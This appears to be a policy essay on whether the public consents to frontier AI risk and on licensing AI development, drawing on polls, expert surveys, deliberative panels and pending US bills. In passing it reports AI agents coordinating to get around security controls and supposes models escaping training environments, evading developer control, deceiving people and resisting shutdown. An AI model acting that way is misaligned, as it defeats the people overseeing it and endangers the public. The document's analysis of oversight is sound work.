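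In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson keeps the right not to be put at risk by others but allows exceptions. Imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but each of them gets to travel, and nearly everyone is better off than if nobody could drive. This test is stricter than cost-benefit analysis, which only requires total benefits to exceed total costs, because the system has to benefit each person. It must also be equitable, so one group can't take nearly all the gains and leave the others barely better off.

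Alder fails Hansson's rule in Malawi if Malawians bear the risk, get none of the treatments and have no say. A defender could reply that Malawians benefit from a larger system, in which countries develop medicines and other technologies that eventually spread. The rule is vulnerable to this reply because almost any imposed risk passes if the system includes all of technology, while almost none does if it includes only one product. A reasonable definition of the system would include activities that create similar risks and that governments could regulate together. For Alder, that means comparing what Malawians gain from frontier AI as a whole with the risk they bear from it.

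People may also disagree with experts about whether a system works to their advantage, so it matters what they think.

### Preferences revealed by behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already live with. Starr compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with the benefits, measured by what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income. Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when the activity is voluntary. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

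The gap between the voluntary and involuntary risks people tolerate suggests that consent matters to them. But people may live with a risk without accepting it, because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it. Inferring consent from exposure therefore has the same weakness as other appeals to tacit consent.

People can find a chatbot useful and still want its developer to slow down, so their use of AI can be a misleading sign of consent to its risks. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of US adults used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly. At least 12% of adults must therefore have been in both groups.

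### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels. But when they could say what the risk should be, they accepted higher risks in return for larger benefits.

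The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether it was voluntary, new or likely to kill many people at once. Two factors, which later work called dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in these ratings. Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that the more people dread a hazard, the riskier they think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths much more closely.

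This research helps explain why an AI-enabled pandemic might worry people more than road accidents that kill as many people on average. It can't show whether that extra worry is justified. Some of the characteristics seem morally important, especially whether people chose the risk and whether it could kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason for concern, although a risk that scientists don't understand may be larger than they think.

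### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In the best recent surveys, most Americans say AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full breakdown of the same poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) is based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. A January Fox News poll, described in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026), found slightly less concern about speed. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives figures from 2023.

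| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |

Many of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", which may be why fewer picked "about right" or "too slow". The share answering "too fast" was nearly the same in the two larger 2026 surveys. The rise since 2023 is less certain because the surveys used different samples and wording.

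Gallup asked US adults whether they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety, a trade-off that a question about speed alone doesn't measure. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup didn't specify how much slower development would be or which treatments might arrive late.

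For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

A campaigner for a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose one, and an opponent that only 21% did. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, which makes it less reliable than AP-NORC's or Pew's. The standards option also mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, which probably increased its support.

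Surveys also bear on delegated consent. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But The Next Web reports that 67% of respondents to a Pew survey didn't trust the government to regulate it, and 59% didn't trust companies. Many Americans apparently want the government to act for them but doubt that it will do so well.

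None of this shows what Malawians think. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed are less concerned about AI than Americans are.

### Is public opinion too unstable to use?

The three poll results fit a consistent ranking, with mandatory standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Support for the ban ranged from 63% to 21% depending on the alternative, just as the acceptability of a risk does. This swing therefore need not support the argument, made by critics of relying on polls, that most people know little about AI and change their answers with the wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar view from a September 2026 poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

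The complaint about knowledge is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. In the published results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 79% of people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The gap doesn't clearly show that better-informed people worry more, because the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. Someone who has heard about those dangers would score higher and also be more worried. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, an unusually high share.

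### What experts expect

If the public knows too little, governments could ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing other participants' responses and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

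The experts rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 kinds. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

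| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new protections | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new protections, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures, it stayed above 10% for five of them and was at least 5% for all 24.

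An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and one who expected a pandemic could both have put their points on "catastrophic", so these figures don't estimate the chance that a million people die. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is clearly right for a million deaths, but less clear for a financial loss. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some members nominated themselves and all rated risks in their own specialities. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although these were for far larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

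The experts held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. For most risks, both groups received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. One expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

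People in that position have the strongest claim to be asked, and an expert panel can't answer for them. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not resolve it. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

### Opinion after deliberation

Researchers who study deliberation instead respond to public ignorance by informing people and then asking them again. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes deliberative polling, in which participants complete a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then retake the survey. The best studies add a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows whether opinions would have changed anyway. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used a control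 group of 1,108 people alongside 1,545 participants in a four-country forum on AI.

In 2017, the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which would impose a risk that people nearby couldn't avoid. At the start, 36.6% wanted to finish them, 27.6% wanted to stop and 35.8% were undecided. After several weeks of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% voted to finish them and 40.5% to stop, and the government resumed construction. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57% already favoured finishing. Deliberation mainly helped undecided people make up their minds and left the balance between the two sides almost unchanged, which is some evidence that uninformed opinion has value.

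How learning about AI changes people's views seems to depend on what they learn about. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found that people came to see AI as more dangerous after a Harvard event about extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin and took questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

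The median overstates the change because respondents chose from broad ranges and the middle person moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one of the study's authors gave it, and there was no control group. The study was much less balanced than a deliberative poll. People who knew little about the subject moved most, by an average of 12 percentage points, so the choice of briefing could strongly affect what a panel concludes.

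Organisers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved by both supporters and critics of AI development. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the result would deserve more weight. A follow-up a year later could show whether the new opinions last. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin used such a follow-up to study voters.

Such panels haven't yet been asked the hardest questions about frontier AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, but they discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that deliberation is especially well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear. A panel that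 included Malawians could deliberate about Alder. This would test hypothetical consent against the views of real people, but the panel's members could not consent for everyone else without being given that authority.

### What would count as strong public buy-in?

One prominent proposal would make public support a condition for building superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that a group of scientists and public figures had called for a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures"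 (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026), but even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would continue until the public accepted it.

The statement doesn't define buy-in. More than 71,000 people have signed it, but the signers are self-selected, so their number doesn't measure the opinion of the public as a whole.

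FLI's survey offers one possible measure of public consent. It counted people as "bought in" if they wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. By that definition, 16% were "bought in", 16% were "ambiguous", and 64% were "not bought in". FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", including people who were content with normal business development.

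Even the 64% is a poor guide to whether the public would accept superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe. Of all respondents, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it. The other 34% in the "not bought in" group would allow it once someone had shown that it was safe and controllable, which is roughly the statement's first condition. If that condition were met, support could rise from 16% to 50%, or to 66% if the ambiguous group agreed as well.

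Who is surveyed matters as much as how the question is worded. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but everyone would bear the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. A worldwide average would include people in Malawi, but responses from large countries could easily outweigh theirs.

A stricter test could require two-thirds support in every region of the world. Representative samples would receive a balanced briefing and then consider a specific proposal, including its estimated risks and alternatives. Their support would have to hold up a year later. The two-thirds figure is a judgement, but there is good reason to require more than a bare majority for a decision that may be irreversible. On FLI's most favourable reading, the United States would be right at that threshold.

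If the test for lifting a prohibition is demanding, it also matters whether the public supports imposing one. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory standards, but that ban would have covered any AI more powerful than today's, not just superintelligence. To measure support for the prohibition itself, governments would need a survey that describes it, including the treatments it might delay, and compares it with strict regulation.

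## Permission to develop

If the public wants limits on superintelligence, somebody needs the power to stop companies from building it. Development permission is authorisation that a company must get before it trains an AI system or develops it further. Suppose Alder's developer plans a more capable successor called Birch. If the law requires development permission, the company can't start Birch's main training run until an official agrees, whereas a law that requires approval only before release lets the company train Birch and use it internally first.

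| Type of rule | Example | Can officials stop the project in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Telling the European Commission about a very large AI model | No |
| Registration | Listing a US drug factory with the regulator | Not if the company files the right details |
| Development permission | A permit to build a US nuclear reactor | Yes |
| Approval before release | Approval to sell a new medicine | They can stop the sale but not the earlier work |
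| Liability after harm | Damages for a defective car | No |
| Prohibition | The ban on biological weapons | Yes, whatever the developer can show |

Governments often require permission and also impose liability for harm. The owner of a US nuclear reactor needs permission to build and operate it, and must also pay for harm it causes, up to a legal limit.

### Reactors and medicines

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo, although its advisers doubted there was enough evidence that it would be safe. Trade unions sued. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could wait until the operating licence to make its final safety finding. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that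 once a company has spent millions on a plant, momentum favours the company over the public. In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of Fermi 1's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Separate permits can also hurt the company. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but the plant never entered commercial service, largely because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Since 1989, US regulators have been able to issue a combined licence that settles most safety questions before construction. They still check that the finished plant matches its licence before the owner loads fuel.

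Companies developing medicines need permission at different stages. A US company may make a new compound and test it on animals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It needs the FDA's agreement before giving the compound to people in a trial, but the trial may begin after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object. To sell the medicine, the company needs explicit approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

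In both industries, officials require permission at the point where the danger begins or where it becomes expensive to turn back. That point is less obvious for AI.

### Why approval at release can be too late

Approval at release is not enough, because a model can do harm before customers have it. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer, Goli Mahdavi, who describes hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in a letter for binding standards and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI (2026)).

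Birch could also cause harm before release in other ways. Thieves could steal its weights as soon as they exist. Developers train agents by letting them act in software environments, and Birch might break out of one during training. The company could also use Birch to design its successor, so a more dangerous model might already be running by the time the company applied to release Birch.

Requiring permission before training is difficult mainly because officials have less to examine. Developers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will reduce a model's average error, but not whether the model will be able to guide a novice through making a virus. Officials therefore have to rely on the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models.

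A regulator could therefore grant permission in stages. If Alder took 10^25 operations to train and Birch takes 10^26, a rule requiring tests at every doubling would mean testing Birch at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 operations and again at the end. Medical regulators learned a similar lesson in 2006, when six volunteers in a trial they had approved in London became critically ill after receiving an experimental antibody within a short time of each other. Under European guidance, researchers should now leave time between the first doses, so that if one person reacts badly they can stop before dosing the others.

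### What triggers the duty

Somebody has to decide which projects need permission, and most proposals start with computing power. A common approximation for the number of operations in a model's initial training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces it trains on. With 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion pieces of text, Birch would need about 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the main American bills, sets its line at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning as well.

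Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations 18 months later using about a fifth of the computing power, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model.

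The July FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. They could keep harmless models from coming under the law as computing budgets grow, but they couldn't extend the law to small models that become dangerous.

A capability trigger is closer to what matters, but nobody can measure Birch's capabilities before training starts, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to look for them carefully. It works better to combine the two triggers, using computing power to determine who has to test during training and the test results to determine what happens next.

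The third option is the size of the developer. The July FRONTIER Act requires registration and published safety frameworks only from "large" developers, which over the previous three years have both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It requires regular assessment by a licensed outside body only for "very large" ones, with both more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore escape registration and outside assessment. Removing the revenue condition would fix this and still spare small startups.

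### What the developer has to show

The July FRONTIER Act uses a cost-benefit test. Licensed assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

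Alder would pass this test at the lower risk estimate and fail it at the higher one. The test compares benefits with risks but does not compare alternatives, so at the lower estimate Alder would pass even if the developer could easily have restricted it to verified hospitals. The test also sets no limit on the risk to any one person.

The bill handles comparisons with rival models more carefully, though not consistently. It excludes risks from information that people could already find in similar form, but only if the source is not another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse Birch's answers by pointing to similar ones from a competitor's model. This rule would stop each release from raising the baseline for the next. Elsewhere, the bill covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes it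 publicly available.

Any standard also needs a way to test whether a developer meets it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations and audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A licensing law that demanded proof of safety now would either block all development or lead officials to accept weak proof.

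This is less of a problem at the start of training, because some of what matters then is easier to check. Before training Birch, its developer could show that its security would resist a serious attempt to steal the weights, that its test environments are isolated from the internet, and that staff can halt the run. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

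### Who has to prove it

Suppose the law allows a model to cause at most 0.1 extra attacks a year. Estimates for Alder run from 0.002 to 0.8, so neither the developer nor the government can prove whether it is within the limit. The outcome then depends on which of them has the burden of proof. A licensing law puts that burden on the developer, so Alder stays off the market. If the law instead lets officials intervene only when they can demonstrate danger, the developer can release it.

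At least until risk estimates improve, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the risk threshold set in law. The case for placing the burden on developers is that they have the model, the data and the money to test it. A company that gains from uncertainty also has little reason to reduce it. The case against is that nobody can prove a general-purpose system will not cause harm, so a strict burden could amount to a ban.

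Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would put the burden on the government to justify blocking a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Next Web reported that officials would have to show a court that the model posed such a risk.

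"Imminent" could be the hardest part to prove. If Alder would cause 0.8 extra attacks a year, the expected number is high, but it is unclear whether an attack is imminent on the day of release, because no attacker has been identified and nothing may happen for months. The July FRONTIER Act has the same problem, since it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Legislators who want officials to act on a risk like Alder's should state a probability and a period, such as a 10% chance within a year.

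The law could also treat an official's silence as consent for small steps and as refusal for large ones, as the FDA's rules do for drug trials and drug sales. Birch's developer could then start training 30 days after filing its plan unless officials objected, but would need explicit approval to publish the weights.

### How permission ends

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment, so officials could halt a training run even though they couldn't refuse to let it begin. The process works as follows:

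1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
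4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The penalty for developing a model without registering is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Very large developers spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, about 900 times that yearly penalty.

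The 90-day limit means the government has to prove its case about four times a year, even if the developer has changed nothing. Under a licence, the developer would instead have to show that it had fixed the problem. The limit is reasonable for an emergency power that an official could misuse, but it is a weak way to deal with a model that stays dangerous.

An order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. In practice, nobody could find every copy. Permission to publish weights can't really be withdrawn, so it should require more evidence than permission to offer a model as a service.

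### The laws and bills compared

Of the notification duties in these texts, only the EU's is already law. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the AI Act's criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the duty can arise before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but must provide evidence. It does not have to stop training while it waits. The Commission can later restrict a model or have it taken off the market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

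*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three American bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Text | Main requirement in advance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Register before developing; outside assessment of the largest developers | Introduced in the House |
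| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing before internal or external deployment | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation by registered outsiders | Circulated privately, then leaked |
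| Sanders–Casar bill (H.R. 10538) | Permits, with a permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced in the House |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing law that covers the release of AI models rather than their development. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would apply earlier, requiring a model to meet federal standards before the company's own staff could use it. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

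Another clause of the SAFE draft comes closest to development permission. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials wouldn't have to approve each training run or predict what a particular model will do. This approach resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo derived for a regulator that knows less than the company.

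Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, and by then Birch and perhaps its successor could be in use. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban still needs something like a permit, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. An official has to decide whether a planned project might produce one.

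An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Like MONITOR, it would regulate the sale of these systems more than their training.

None of these American bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described another draft, by Senate negotiators, that combined a power to block models with a duty of care and would have overridden state laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

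State laws matter more in the meantime. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on these subjects. Its parent bill, the Great American AI Act, had a similar clause. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that the bill was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this clause made it harmful on balance.

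American developers already face a form of review before release. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Informal review is quick to set up, but Congress has given it no standard, no deadline and no route of appeal. Officials could therefore delay an out-of-favour developer's model for reasons unrelated to safety, or give a well-connected developer an easy review. The July FRONTIER Act would have restricted this practice by making the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

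### Constitutional limits in the United States

A law that requires permission to publish something is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. This protection applies to AI only if code and model weights count as speech.

In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the rehearing took place. In 2001, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on sharing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

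Weights fit the second case better, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, and the government would restrict them for what they let a computer do. Training looks even less like speech, though the Supreme Court said in 2011, in a case about violent video games, that restricting the creation of speech is no different from restricting its distribution. A requirement to get a permit before training a model above a computing threshold would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge, while a ban on publishing weights would be easier to challenge.

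If courts treated weights as speech, the process for restricting them would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The July FRONTIER Act allows up to 45 days before a court can review most challenges to an order. Anthropic's requirement that the government persuade a court first would be much safer legally, but slower in an emergency.

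Due process is less of an obstacle. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, with a hearing afterwards. The risk that a model might help start a pandemic is at least as good a reason to act first, provided the developer gets a prompt hearing.

Congress can also let officials set much of the standard. It must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935, and it applied the test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). An instruction to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk would very probably pass. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also let a federal agency use a private body as an adviser because the agency kept the final say. That is a good reason to have outside evaluators report to officials, who make the decision.

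Compulsory licensing of AI is harder to justify if an agency imposes it without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. A general law on trade or defence might not be clear enough to support such licensing, so the present review depends on companies' cooperation.

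Trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it promised to keep a company's pesticide data secret and then disclosed them. If the law already allowed disclosure when the company submitted the data, the company had no such claim. A licensing law should therefore state from the start what officials may publish. The July FRONTIER Act gives evaluators unredacted access. It lets developers redact trade secrets from public reports, but developers must explain each redaction, and officials can check whether it goes too far.

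### The case for licensing

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with licensing and other safety rules. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do and can pay for the harm they cause. It works badly when the harm exceeds a company's assets or when victims can't prove who caused it.

Liability is useful for smaller harms, but preventing a catastrophe requires a rule that applies beforehand, even though AI developers know more than regulators. Suppose Birch's developer is worth $500 billion and an attack kills a million people. At $14.2 million per life, the harm is $14.2 trillion. The company could pay at most about 3.5% of that, and would pay nothing if everyone died, so it has far too little financial reason to prevent the attack.

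Licensing can also help companies that want to be more careful but fear losing to a rival. Microsoft has called for mandatory testing and legal limits on development, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in December that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, as Newsweek reported. Large companies might also want rules because they can afford to follow them and new competitors can't.

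### Evidence from licensed industries

Regulators can come to serve the companies they license. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An inquiry for Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

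A law can address the causes of these failures. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their results. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

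Pollution is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so the effect might be smaller for AI. Still, the July FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their own assessors, despite the lesson. It requires assessors to be independent of the industry and allows their licences to be revoked, but protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. Anthropic's draft would likewise let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny).

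The evidence on whether licensing protects large companies is mixed. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the second. Small companies were less likely to go first. Licensing therefore put small pioneers at a disadvantage, but it also delayed the leader more than its followers, partly because regulators had learned what to ask. Training a frontier model already costs so much that few small companies attempt it, so a permit that applies only at the frontier would add little to that barrier. The permit could matter more if efficiency gains let smaller companies catch up.

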